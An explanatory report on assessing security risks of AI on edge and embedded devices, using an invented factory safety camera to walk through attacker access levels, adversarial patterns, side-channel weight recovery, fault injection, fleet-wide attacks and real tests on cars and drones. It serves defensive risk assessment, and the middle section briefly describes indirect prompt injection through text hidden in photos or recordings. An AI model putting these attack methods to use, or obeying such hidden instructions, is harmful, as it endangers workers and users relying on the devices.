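# Security risk assessment for AI on edge and embedded devices, and who is responsible for it

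## What is AI on a device, and what has to be protected?

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that produces the data, instead of in a data centre. Examples include phones that transcribe speech offline, driver-assistance cameras, medical monitors, drones and the controllers of industrial machines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes in guidance effective July 2026 that such a device can still depend on the cloud. Developers usually train the model centrally and then copy it to the device, which often relies on the cloud for new model versions, for monitoring or as a fallback. Organisations choose edge AI because it responds faster, sends less data over the network and keeps working when the connection drops.

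Embedded AI is edge AI inside a product with a fixed purpose, often on a small processor. TinyML is the smallest kind, in which models run on microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers that can work for long periods on a battery. Definitions of its limits vary. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical definition as under 1 milliwatt of power, often with 32 to 512 kilobytes of working memory. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) includes devices with up to 500 milliwatts and about a megabyte of memory. Because the two power limits differ by a factor of 500, a claim that some protection is "too heavy for TinyML" is hard to assess without knowing which chip it refers to.

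### From an image to an action

One invented example is a camera that hangs above a robot cell in a factory and slows the robot arm when someone comes near. Customers have 5,000 identical units in use, and the manufacturer updates them over the network. In the camera's first design, only the output of its AI model slows the arm. There is no light barrier, pressure mat or separate distance sensor. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises against this arrangement and recommends a safe fallback that works without the AI where AI acts on physical equipment.

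In the invented camera, the image sensor delivers a video frame to preprocessing software, which crops it, shrinks it to the model's input size and converts each pixel's brightness into the model's number format. The model is a neural network, a sequence of layers in which each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, which were fixed during training, and adds up the products. An accelerator, a circuit that performs many multiplications at once, does most of this arithmetic. The last layer produces a score for "person present". Ordinary program code compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is high enough, sends the arm's controller the command to slow down.

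On a microcontroller, the weights sit with the program code in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Intermediate results go in working memory, which is much scarcer. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) lists working-memory figures between 76 and 254 kilobytes for three models that only recognise spoken keywords. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a model that outgrows this memory can fail silently or become unstable.

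This shortage is the reason for quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers commonly train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and many microcontrollers have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, proposed a scheme in which the device calculates with integers alone, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) still describes it as the basis of modern 8-bit deployment. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for the company's software for running models on devices, gives the conversion rule:

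real value = (8-bit integer − zero point) × scale

The scale is the size of one step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for a real zero. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) uses the example of values between −1 and +3. Eight bits allow 256 integers, from −128 to 127, so the scale is 4/256 = 0.015625, and the zero point is −64. If a layer produces the value 0.7, which is 44.8 steps above zero, the device rounds to 45, adds the zero point and stores −19. This converts back to (−19 + 64) × 0.015625 = 0.703125, an error of about 0.003. A value of 3.4 lies outside the range, so the device would store the largest integer, 127, which stands for only 2.98. In exchange for these errors, each number takes up one byte instead of four.

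The same rule applies to the camera's final score. For a common last step that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, Google prescribes a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128. A score of 0.80 then becomes the integer 77, and a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0. In the first design, whether the arm slows down for a person depends on whether one 8-bit integer is at least zero. Rounding can push a borderline frame across that threshold, so developers have to test the quantized model as well as the one they trained.

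### What differs from a data centre

A data centre's owner can control who reaches the hardware, but a camera's maker loses that control once the camera is sold, because customers, electricians, resellers and thieves may all handle it. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of edge AI security, that edge devices have much less protection against manipulation than central systems, whose behaviour the owner can monitor without gaps. Someone who holds the device can try to read its memory through the debug connections that engineers use during development. They can also measure its power use, radiation or timing, which leak information about the calculation (a side channel), or disturb the chip so that it computes wrongly or skips a check (fault injection). Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers by their level of access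 into four profiles, A1 to A4, ranging from people who can only choose inputs to people with a chip laboratory.

Limited memory and power also make a device harder to defend, because encryption, monitoring and tamper detection must share them with the model. Updates are difficult too, because an offline device cannot receive a correction and a factory may allow restarts only during planned stoppages. Models need updates even when nobody attacks them since, as Pavan and colleagues point out, the data a device encounters in use rarely match the training data. New work clothes or different lighting could cause such a mismatch for the hypothetical camera.

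The number of copies also helps an attacker, who can study the invented camera by buying a used unit and taking it apart at leisure, without entering the factory he is interested in. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) describe the equivalent for vehicles, an analyst with a part from the spare-parts market and no time limit. They observe that any unit will do when the asset is identical across units. The 5,000 cameras share one model, but the manufacturer can design each one to have its own secret keys.

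Devices that run AI still need ordinary security work. Oesch and colleagues cite Verkada, which makes security cameras with onboard AI. In 2021 intruders gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras without needing to attack the AI model, after the company had neglected strong passwords, encryption of customer data and network controls.

### Attacks on the model

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a model make mistakes, to steal it, to alter it or to extract its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. Evasion misleads a finished model through its inputs, such as a printed pattern on a jacket that keeps the camera from detecting the wearer. Poisoning interferes with training, for instance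 by adding manipulated images to the training data. Model extraction recovers a model's weights or builds a working imitation of the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small white square in the image.

These attacks can build on one another. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, although a supplier who controls the training code can also plant one. Extraction is often a step toward evasion. An attacker with a copy of the detector on his own computer can test thousands of patterns unnoticed, then take the best one to a factory.

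### Five security goals

The question "Is the model secure?" is therefore too broad. Oesch and colleagues divide model security into five goals, which they call independent of one another. The table applies these goals to the invented camera.

| Goal | What it means for the invented camera | How the camera can meet it and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of the model and its keys | Nobody can read out the weights or the secret keys | The weights stay secret, and a patterned jacket still hides its wearer |
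| Integrity of the model, its settings and its updates | Only approved versions run | The approved version contains a backdoor from training |
| Correct execution from input to output | The camera processes the actual frame without error, and the right result reaches the arm | The calculation is correct while somebody recovers the weights from the chip's power use |
| Robustness against adversarial inputs, and protection of the training data | Patterns do not mislead the detector, and its outputs reveal nothing about the people in the training images | The detector resists patterns, but a disturbed chip skips the comparison with the threshold |
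| Containment and recovery across the fleet | The maker can find, isolate and repair compromised cameras | The maker blocks a stolen camera but cannot recall the weights that the thief has copied |

Separating these goals is useful mainly for testing security claims. For example, "the model is encrypted" concerns only the first goal, and often only part of it, because a model encrypted in storage may be unencrypted in memory while it runs. The fourth goal combines resistance to misleading inputs with the privacy of training data. A model can have either without the other, so it is better to check them separately.

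The importance of each goal also depends on the product. For the hypothetical camera, a failure of integrity, correct execution or robustness could directly cause an injury. Theft of the model would first cost the manufacturer money, and would endanger workers only if someone used the copy to prepare an evasion attack. Privacy would matter more for a medical monitor trained on patient data.

### From threat to residual risk

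A threat is something that could cause harm through the system. In the robot cell, it might be an employee under pressure to raise output who wants the arm to stop slowing down. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as the detector's failure on certain patterns. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also covers weak procedures and internal controls, so an update process that lets one person release software unchecked is also a vulnerability.

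Attack feasibility is how easily someone can carry out an attack, given the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. Impact is how bad the consequences are if the attack succeeds. Both terms come from ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts using the standard rate feasibility in four levels from very low to high. They also rate impact on safety, money, operation and privacy in four levels from negligible to severe. The employee with the pattern has plenty of opportunity because he works beside the camera every day, but finding a pattern that works is harder. If the attack succeeds, the impact could be a crushed hand.

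UN Regulation No. 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit vulnerabilities and so harm an organisation or a person. The vehicle standard pairs impact with feasibility, while definitions collected by NIST pair it with likelihood. An easy attack that nobody has reason to attempt is feasible but unlikely. A new product also has no past incidents from which to estimate likelihood.

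Residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions, as in NIST's *residual risk* entry. If the manufacturer of the invented camera added a light barrier, the patterned jacket would be much less dangerous, but the barrier could fail or be misaligned. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### Stages and roles

Wingarz and colleagues divide the life of an AI application into training, inference (using the finished model) and maintenance. For a physical product, the list also needs to include designing the product, building the model into hardware and disposing of the product.

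| Stage | What happens to the invented camera |
|---|---|
| Design | The manufacturer decides what the camera does and what else, if anything, slows the arm |
| Training | Developers collect images and train the person detector |
| Integration | Developers quantize the detector and combine it with chip, software and robot controller |
| Release | The manufacturer approves a version and ships it |
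| Operation | Factories use the cameras, and the manufacturer monitors and updates them |
| Disposal | The owner erases model, data and keys before the unit leaves his hands |

Operation is usually the longest of these stages. UN Regulation No. 155 defines a vehicle type's post-production phase as lasting until the last vehicle of that type is out of use. The same reasoning suits a camera that may hang in a factory years after the manufacturer has stopped selling it. Some devices, though not the invented camera, also continue training in the field, which makes poisoning possible during operation.

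Six roles share the work:

- Developers train, shrink and test the model and write the software around it.
- The product owner decides what the product does, what it may cost and when it ships.
- The security team examines how someone could attack the product and rates the risks.
- Suppliers provide chips, software libraries, training data or finished models.
- The device maker sells the finished device under its name.
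- The operator, here the factory, installs and runs the device.

In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. Roles can also move between organisations, along with their legal duties. Wingarz and colleagues note that users of edge AI can retrain and host models themselves. A factory that retrained the detector on pictures of its own staff would take over part of the developers' work, including keeping track of who had access to those pictures.

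## What can an attacker do with each degree of access?

What an attacker can do to an edge device depends first on what they can access. Oesch and colleagues define four attacker profiles, which the table applies to the hypothetical camera above the robot cell.

| Profile | Access | Possible attacker on the invented camera |
|---|---|---|
| A1, inputs and queries | Chooses what the sensor records and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design | A worker who walks past in different clothes and watches whether the arm slows |
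| A2, software control | Controls an application, the operating system or a driver outside the protected part of the processor | An intruder who has taken over the camera through the factory network |
| A3, captured device | Holds a unit, reads its storage, tries its debug ports, measures its power use or radiation, attempts limited fault injection | A competitor who has bought a used camera |
| A4, laboratory access | Also opens the chip and works on its interior | A specialist laboratory that the competitor pays |

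The numbers rise roughly with access, but Oesch and colleagues warn against reading them as a strict hierarchy. Somebody who holds a camera does not automatically control the code in its trusted execution environment, the isolated part of the processor that the operating system cannot read or change. Conversely, some fault attacks need no physical access to the chip. In the CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020) attacks, researchers used software commands for the processor's power management to make it miscalculate, and so broke two widely used trusted execution environments, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX. An assessment that considers fault injection only for attackers with physical access would miss both attacks.

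Access also depends on location. Someone who buys a used camera can do anything to that unit but has no access to the one in the factory. A worker there can stand in front of the lens without any equipment, so a serious attack may need both people.

A profile alone gives little indication of how much effort an attack takes. Oesch and colleagues therefore want every security claim to state the attacker's budget as well: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. They treat compromised suppliers and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios. An attacker with the key that authenticates updates could send manipulated software to all 5,000 cameras in the invented example without physical access to any of them.

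### A1: choosing the input

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, write evasion as an optimisation problem, a search for the smallest change to an input that changes the model's answer:

minimise ‖ε‖ₚ subject to f(x + ε) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the class that the model assigns to it, and ε is the change to the pixels. In a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x + ε) = t, where t is a particular wrong class. The expression ‖ε‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and p determines how it is measured. For p = 2 it is the ordinary geometric length, for p = ∞ the largest change to any single pixel, and for p = 0 the number of changed pixels. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports that published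 attacks misled classifiers of small photographs about 30% of the time by changing one pixel, and more than 95% of the time by changing at most ten.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how fast the model's error would rise or fall if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest method brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount, whichever increases the error. Stronger methods repeat this in small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a common benchmark, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that is zero only when a wrong class has the highest score.

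Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's scores. He submits the image once with a pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker, then divides the difference in score by the difference in brightness:

slope ≈ (g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here g is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, eᵢ selects pixel i, and h is the size of the trial change. Estimating the complete gradient for even a 28-by-28-pixel image would take 1,568 queries. The method also needs scores, but with the invented camera the attacker sees only whether the arm slows. Other attacks need only the decision, but they have less information at each step.

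The attacker's other option is to develop adversarial inputs on a substitute model. These inputs often transfer, meaning that they also mislead other models with the same task. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2023) measured this for a network that recognises handwritten digits on a microcontroller. They labelled a tenth of the training images with the device's answers and trained a substitute on them. After about 6,000 queries, 56.61% of their adversarial images also misled the device. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which an outsider would first have to guess or find out.

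All these calculations assume that the attacker can set pixel values directly. But an attacker in front of a camera controls only what he wears, carries or puts up in the scene, so he usually uses a printed pattern. The pattern covers one area, such as the front of a jacket, and can be as conspicuous as he likes. Because the wearer moves, the attacker optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. He also limits the colours to those that a printer can reproduce. As a result, the pattern usually works less well on any single frame than a digital change made for that frame.

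A safety function makes the attacker's task even harder. The hypothetical camera checks every frame, and the arm slows as soon as one score reaches the threshold. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, it would hide him in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher because neighbouring frames are similar, but the success rate per image still overstates the danger here.

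### What quantization changes

Quantization would be a convenient defence if its rounding removed small malicious changes, because many devices already run quantized models. Bernhard and colleagues tested this in 2019 on networks with 1 to 4 bits per number. One of their two test sets was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Their unquantized network classified 89% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly.

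Against the simplest gradient attack, the 1-bit network still classified 66% of the images correctly, compared with 12% for the unquantized network. Almost all of this advantage disappeared against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the 1-bit network classified 11% correctly, the 4-bit network 5% and the unquantized network 3%.

The explanation is that rounding distorts the gradient. When a device rounds its intermediate results, a small trial change may leave a value on the same rounding step, which makes the estimated slope zero, or push it to the next step, which makes the estimate very large. Bernhard and colleagues call this effect gradient masking. Because of it, the 4-bit network still classified 73% of the images correctly under the attack that estimates slopes from scores, while the unquantized network classified none correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoided much of the problem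 by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. In networks with quantized weights but full-precision intermediate results, the masking disappeared, and the score-based attack succeeded on every image.

The invented camera uses eight bits, which give steps sixteen times finer than four bits over the same range, so there should be less masking. The 2023 microcontroller experiment fits this expectation. Coqueret and colleagues used the same score-based method against an 8-bit network and found working adversarial images, although they needed fairly large changes, which they attribute to the rounding of the input. The experiment tested only one network on an easy task, so it does not establish how robust 8-bit detectors are in general, but it does rule out treating quantization as a precaution in its own right.

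Bernhard and colleagues found that quantization interfered with transfer. Adversarial images made for a full-precision network often failed against a quantized version, since rounding can map the original and the manipulated value to the same number. Carlini–Wagner images transferred better when the researchers allowed larger changes. This interference gives the invented camera little protection, because an attacker who copies the 8-bit model from a unit can optimise against the exact version the factory uses.

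Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on devices. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers in the sample addressed them.

### Instructions in pictures and sound

A device that runs a language model has a further weakness at this level of access, and an attacker may not need optimisation to exploit it. The model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the content of a photograph, document or recording as one sequence, without a reliable boundary between instructions and other content. An attacker can therefore place an instruction in that content, such as small print on a poster that someone photographs, text in almost the same colour as its background, or a sentence in the background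 of a recording. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

The damage depends on what the product allows the model to do. If the model only describes pictures for the user, the attacker can make it give a false description. If it can also send messages or open a door, the hidden instruction may lead to an action the user didn't request. The invented camera has no language model, so the words "no person here" on a jacket would affect its detector only as a pattern of light and dark pixels. A later version that let workers give spoken orders to the robot would need a new assessment of this risk.

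### A2: controlling the software

An attacker who controls the software around a model rarely needs an adversarial input. In the invented camera, he could replace the model file, supply an old picture of the empty cell in place of the live frame, or suppress the command to the robot. He could also raise the threshold for "person present", an 8-bit integer, from 0 to 127, so that the arm would slow only for scores of at least 0.996. The model would be unchanged, so it would pass any check of its integrity.

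Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, likewise list altered sensor buffers and redirected model execution as possible effects of malicious firmware. They describe the mechanism without measuring it, but little measurement is needed to show that it is possible, because software that can write to a buffer can change what the model receives. How easily an attacker gets that access depends on each product's ordinary software security.

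Copying a model can be easier than changing it. On phones, the model often comes inside an app's installation package, which every customer can download. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who opens such a package with ordinary analysis tools and extracts the model. Every user of such an app may therefore have this kind of access.

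Encrypting the stored file prevents that attack, but an attacker with sufficient privileges can still read the weights from memory while the model runs. A trusted execution environment can protect the decrypted weights from him, but Oesch and colleagues point out that edge versions usually have little secure memory, so most designs protect only some of the layers.

The accelerator's driver, the program through which the operating system controls it, moves data between applications and the accelerator and often runs with high privileges. If the driver fails to check which memory an application may use, a harmless-looking app could read another app's model or take over the operating system. A product team that adds an accelerator should therefore count the driver among the ways into the whole device, even if no attacker wants the model. On many small microcontrollers, the network code, the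 model and the application share one memory with no separation between them, so a single programming error in the network code can expose all three.

### A3: storage and debug ports

An attacker who has the device in hand will usually try the easiest method first. If the flash memory is a separate chip, the attacker can try to read it directly. If it is built into the processor, a debug port may give access unless the manufacturer has locked it.

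Locks and encryption can fail too. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the customer configures with a file. In the Starbleed attack, which Oesch and colleagues cite, researchers broke both the encryption and the authentication of this file on two families of Xilinx FPGAs. They needed access only to the interface for loading the file. The flaw does not necessarily affect other families. A device maker who sees "encrypted configuration" listed as a feature still has to check how strong the protection is on the exact chip they buy.

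Locked storage does not protect a model's weights if they later travel between chips in readable form over an exposed connection. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes an attack that inferred a network's architecture from electromagnetic emissions or from activity on PCI Express, a common connection between processors and accelerators. It also lists the Hermes Attack, which reproduced a model with identical architecture and parameters.

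### A3: measuring the calculation

If an attacker gets nothing from the ports and storage, they can measure the chip while it runs. Each bit that changes value draws a little current and disturbs the electromagnetic field, so the chip's power use and radiation vary slightly with the numbers in the calculation. A single recording of this variation over time, called a trace, is mostly noise, so attackers use statistical methods to combine many traces and find the part that depends on the data.

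Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights in this way from Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers with a graphics processor for products such as cameras and drones. They exploited the fact that a chip cannot add up a whole layer at once. It forms a series of partial sums:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

Suppose the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous partial sum sⱼ₋₁. He guesses the weight wⱼ, calculates the next partial sum for every recorded input, and predicts how many bits the chip had to change each time. For the correct guess, the predictions correlate with the measured radiation, so he keeps that weight and moves on to the next. This lets him search for one weight at a time, since searching for the whole model at once would be infeasible. For a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5, each search covers about 35,000 candidates.

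On the older Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, using 16-bit numbers. They needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record and one or two more to align. Each parameter then took six minutes to recover, or about 40 days for all 9,564 on a single machine. The complete network has millions of parameters, and every million would add roughly eleven years on one machine, but the work divides easily among many processors. The researchers considered a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or a state.

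On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered fewer parameters, 316 from the first layer of a network with 8-bit weights. They used up to 3 million traces, which took only a day to record. Later layers are harder to attack because this chip multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in one instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who can choose inputs that set three of the four values to zero only has to guess one weight at a time. Horvath and colleagues demonstrated this on a single-layer network but did not establish whether it works deep inside a larger one. The chip's efficient 8-bit arithmetic therefore gave some accidental protection, but a device maker should not rely on it.

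The attacker also had to know the network's architecture and have a second, identical device on which to learn where the weights leak. Neither requirement is hard to meet if the device is mass-produced and uses a published architecture. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which the maker of the invented camera cannot do once a customer owns the unit.

An attacker may also be able to use measurements to recover a secret architecture. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator whose internal design is not public. They recovered the type and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy in tests on well-known networks such as ResNet-50. They ran candidate layers on the device, recorded the radiation and looked for the best match with the unknown model. Working layer by layer keeps the number of comparisons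 manageable. With 100 candidates for each of ten layers, for example, the attacker makes 1,000 comparisons instead of the 100 to the tenth power needed to try all combinations. The attack requires the ability to run other models on the device, and it recovers no weights. It supplies the architecture that a weight-recovery attack has to assume, although neither study combined both steps on one chip.

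### A3: reading scores and images

An attacker who only wants to mislead the camera may not need the weights. Coqueret and colleagues targeted a digit recogniser's output scores, which the device did not reveal. The network ran on an Arm Cortex-M7, a common microcontroller core, at 216 MHz. Its last step loads each of the ten scores from memory to find the highest, and this loading leaks information about the scores.

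The researchers first recorded 1.9 million traces on a copy of the device, where they knew the scores, and trained a second neural network to recover the scores from the radiation. On the target, this network recovered all ten scores within five traces. A classical statistical method reached an average success rate of only about 66% after eleven traces and always failed on one of the ten scores.

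With the scores, Coqueret and colleagues could estimate gradients as if the device had made the scores public. They allowed each adversarial image up to 10,000 rounds of five traces, or 50,000 traces in total. All the images this procedure produced misled the device, compared with 56.61% of those made on the substitute. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the procedure tests each image on the target and counts it as finished only when it works, which leaves out the cases where 10,000 rounds were not enough. The laboratory conditions also helped the attacker, since the researchers had added a signal that marked the start of the calculation.

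The long preparation is less of a deterrent than a reader might assume from the figure of 1.9 million, because Coqueret and colleagues expect it to work against other models built with the same software library on the same hardware. The leak sits in that library's standard last step. A device maker that hides the scores from users therefore hinders an attacker who can only query the device, but may not stop one who has bought a unit.

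Attackers can also use measurements to recover the input. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) used the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions and a generative neural network to reconstruct images the chip was processing. This is of limited use with a captured camera, since the buyer already knows what is in front of it. It matters more where somebody could measure a device, such as a shared medical scanner that analyses images on the spot, while it handles another person's data.

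### A3: disturbing the calculation

An attacker can inject faults by very briefly disturbing the supply voltage or the clock signal. Dumont and colleagues describe these techniques as low-cost and say that attackers use faults to bypass PIN checks and the authentication of software at start-up, among other things. An attacker who made the invented camera skip its software signature check could run their own program on that unit and perhaps read out the model.

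A fault can also change the model's answer. In the invented camera, a score of 0.80 is stored as the integer 77, or 01001101 in binary. If a fault changes the first bit to 1 when the model scores a person, the number becomes −51, which stands for a score of 0.30. That is below the threshold, so the camera would miss the person.

However, such a fault affects only the unit on the bench, and an attacker who can probe the camera above the robot cell could also disable it by covering the lens. For most products, the greater danger from physical fault injection is therefore that it reveals firmware, keys, weights or other information the attacker can use elsewhere. Faults that software can trigger need separate treatment, because an intruder could cause them over the network while the device is in use.

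### A4: opening the chip

In the laboratory, the attacker removes the packaging and works on the chip itself. He can touch internal lines with fine needles and read signals that never leave the chip. He can also use a laser to cause faults far more precisely than through the power supply.

Dumont and colleagues opened an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller from the back and aimed a laser at its flash memory while the processor read a 32-bit number. They could choose which of the 32 bits to change by moving the beam sideways, and they changed two at once with a second beam. They could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. The stored number did not change, so a later check of the memory would find nothing wrong.

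Their program only read a test number and contained no neural network. They connect the experiment to simulations by other researchers, who reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 8-bit weights, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. A combined attack is plausible and worrying, but the two results do not establish that it would work, because the simulated attacker needed to know the weights to find the 13 most damaging bits and could flip bits in both directions.

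The same line of work shows a modest benefit of quantization. In a full-precision network, flipping the most significant exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight ruined the model, because it changes the weight enormously. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a single fault can only change it to another of its 256 possible values.

### From one unit to the fleet

An attacker who captures one device can use it to prepare attacks on devices they have never touched, if those devices run the same model. An input optimised on the captured copy is also optimised for every other copy.

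Zhang and colleagues measured how this undermines protection that looks effective on a single device. They tested adversarial training, in which developers include misleading images in the training data, among other methods. When attacker and target had identical copies, it stopped none of the attacks, because the attacker had designed the images against the adversarially trained model. Networks with random elements did little better, resisting at most 5.19% of single attempts, a figure that fell to 0.78% after ten attempts.

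The researchers also gave each device a differently altered version of the model. An attacker who knew the common original succeeded in 80.03% of cases, but one who knew only the altered version on their own device succeeded in 45.51%. Varying the model between devices therefore makes a captured device considerably less useful to an attacker, as long as the original stays secret. A developer's laptop or a supplier's server that holds the original would then be a more attractive target than any camera.

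These figures come from tests of image classifiers on digital images whose pixels the attacker could change freely. A printed pattern seen through a lens would lose some of its effect, and a person detector may behave differently. The comparison between identical and altered copies is more informative than the absolute percentages. Oesch and colleagues add that the benefit of using different models probably shrinks as the attacker captures more units, and they want researchers to report how results change with that number.

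Besides model weights, units share firmware and communication protocols. Oesch and colleagues mention that extracting these also helps an attacker to prepare attacks on the remaining devices. Each of the invented cameras has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that unit. A programming error in their shared update software would be far more serious, because he could exploit it in every camera he can reach over the network. The factories would notice at once if he switched the cameras off, so he might instead make subtle changes to the model that take effect only under particular conditions. Oesch and colleagues consider such changes the more insidious threat.

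## How often do such attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most published success rates come from models that researchers ran themselves. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Judging how likely an attack is therefore also requires tests on commercial products and records of real attacks.

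### Cars that read traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early test in which manipulated speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The test did not show how other cars would react.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used three published attacks, which put stickers on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign so that the car overlooks it. Car makers keep their models secret, so the researchers optimised the stickers on two public detectors and relied on them to fool the cars' models too. They first tested their versions of the attacks on the models that the original papers had targeted, and got success rates of 60.5% to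 98.7%, close to or above those in the papers. Then they drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

The stickers worked every time in two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unknown models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

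The 6.67% average describes none of these cars well. Three resisted every sticker, and the fourth missed the stop sign every time with two of the six stickers. The study is good evidence that a pattern made for one model will probably fail on an unknown product. It doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed on a particular product, and the maker of the fourth car would have been wrong to feel reassured by the average.

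Wang and colleagues tested each combination only three times. They point out that 30 runs would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed. The low speed probably made the attack harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the stickers had to work for much longer than they would on most roads.

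### Why success in single frames is not enough

Part of the explanation is that cars can keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

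This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the car see a false one. Suppose the approach consists of m segments, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack works in each segment with probability x. If the segments are independent, the probabilities of success are:

hiding a real sign = xᵐ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five segments of the approach to a sign, it hides a real sign 3% of the time, because it must work in every segment, and creates a false sign 97% of the time, because it needs to work in only one. Real attacks also work unevenly over distance. One of the three attacks hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, even though the attacker knew the model, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. After allowing for the system's memory of signs it had already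 detected, Wang and colleagues calculated a success rate of 6.6%.

Memory does not explain all the results, however, because the one car without it resisted all the stickers and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the detectors may have mattered more in these cases, but the researchers could not examine the manufacturers' software to check.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker could slow production more easily than stay hidden from the invented camera, because slowing production takes only one false detection. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar imbalance in simulated driving. Attacks that made a car stop for no reason often also worked on other driving systems, while attacks with other aims needed more adaptation.

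Software around the model can also compensate for its errors. In the same simulations, other modules could prevent a car from following wrong steering commands from a misled model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects without affecting the behaviour of the complete driving system. In the first design of the hypothetical camera, the model's output alone determines whether the arm slows, so the manufacturer could not use the results from cars to justify a lower rating.

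### Drones that follow a person

Attacks on drones worked much better in tests. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked camera drones that follow a person at a constant distance. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its image and flies forward or backward to keep the box the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking model draw a smaller box. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

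The researchers built a drone with a tracking model they knew, and the attack always brought it close enough to catch it, crash it or attack its sensors. The attack also worked on three products whose models they did not know: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Their demonstrations ended with captured or crashed drones.

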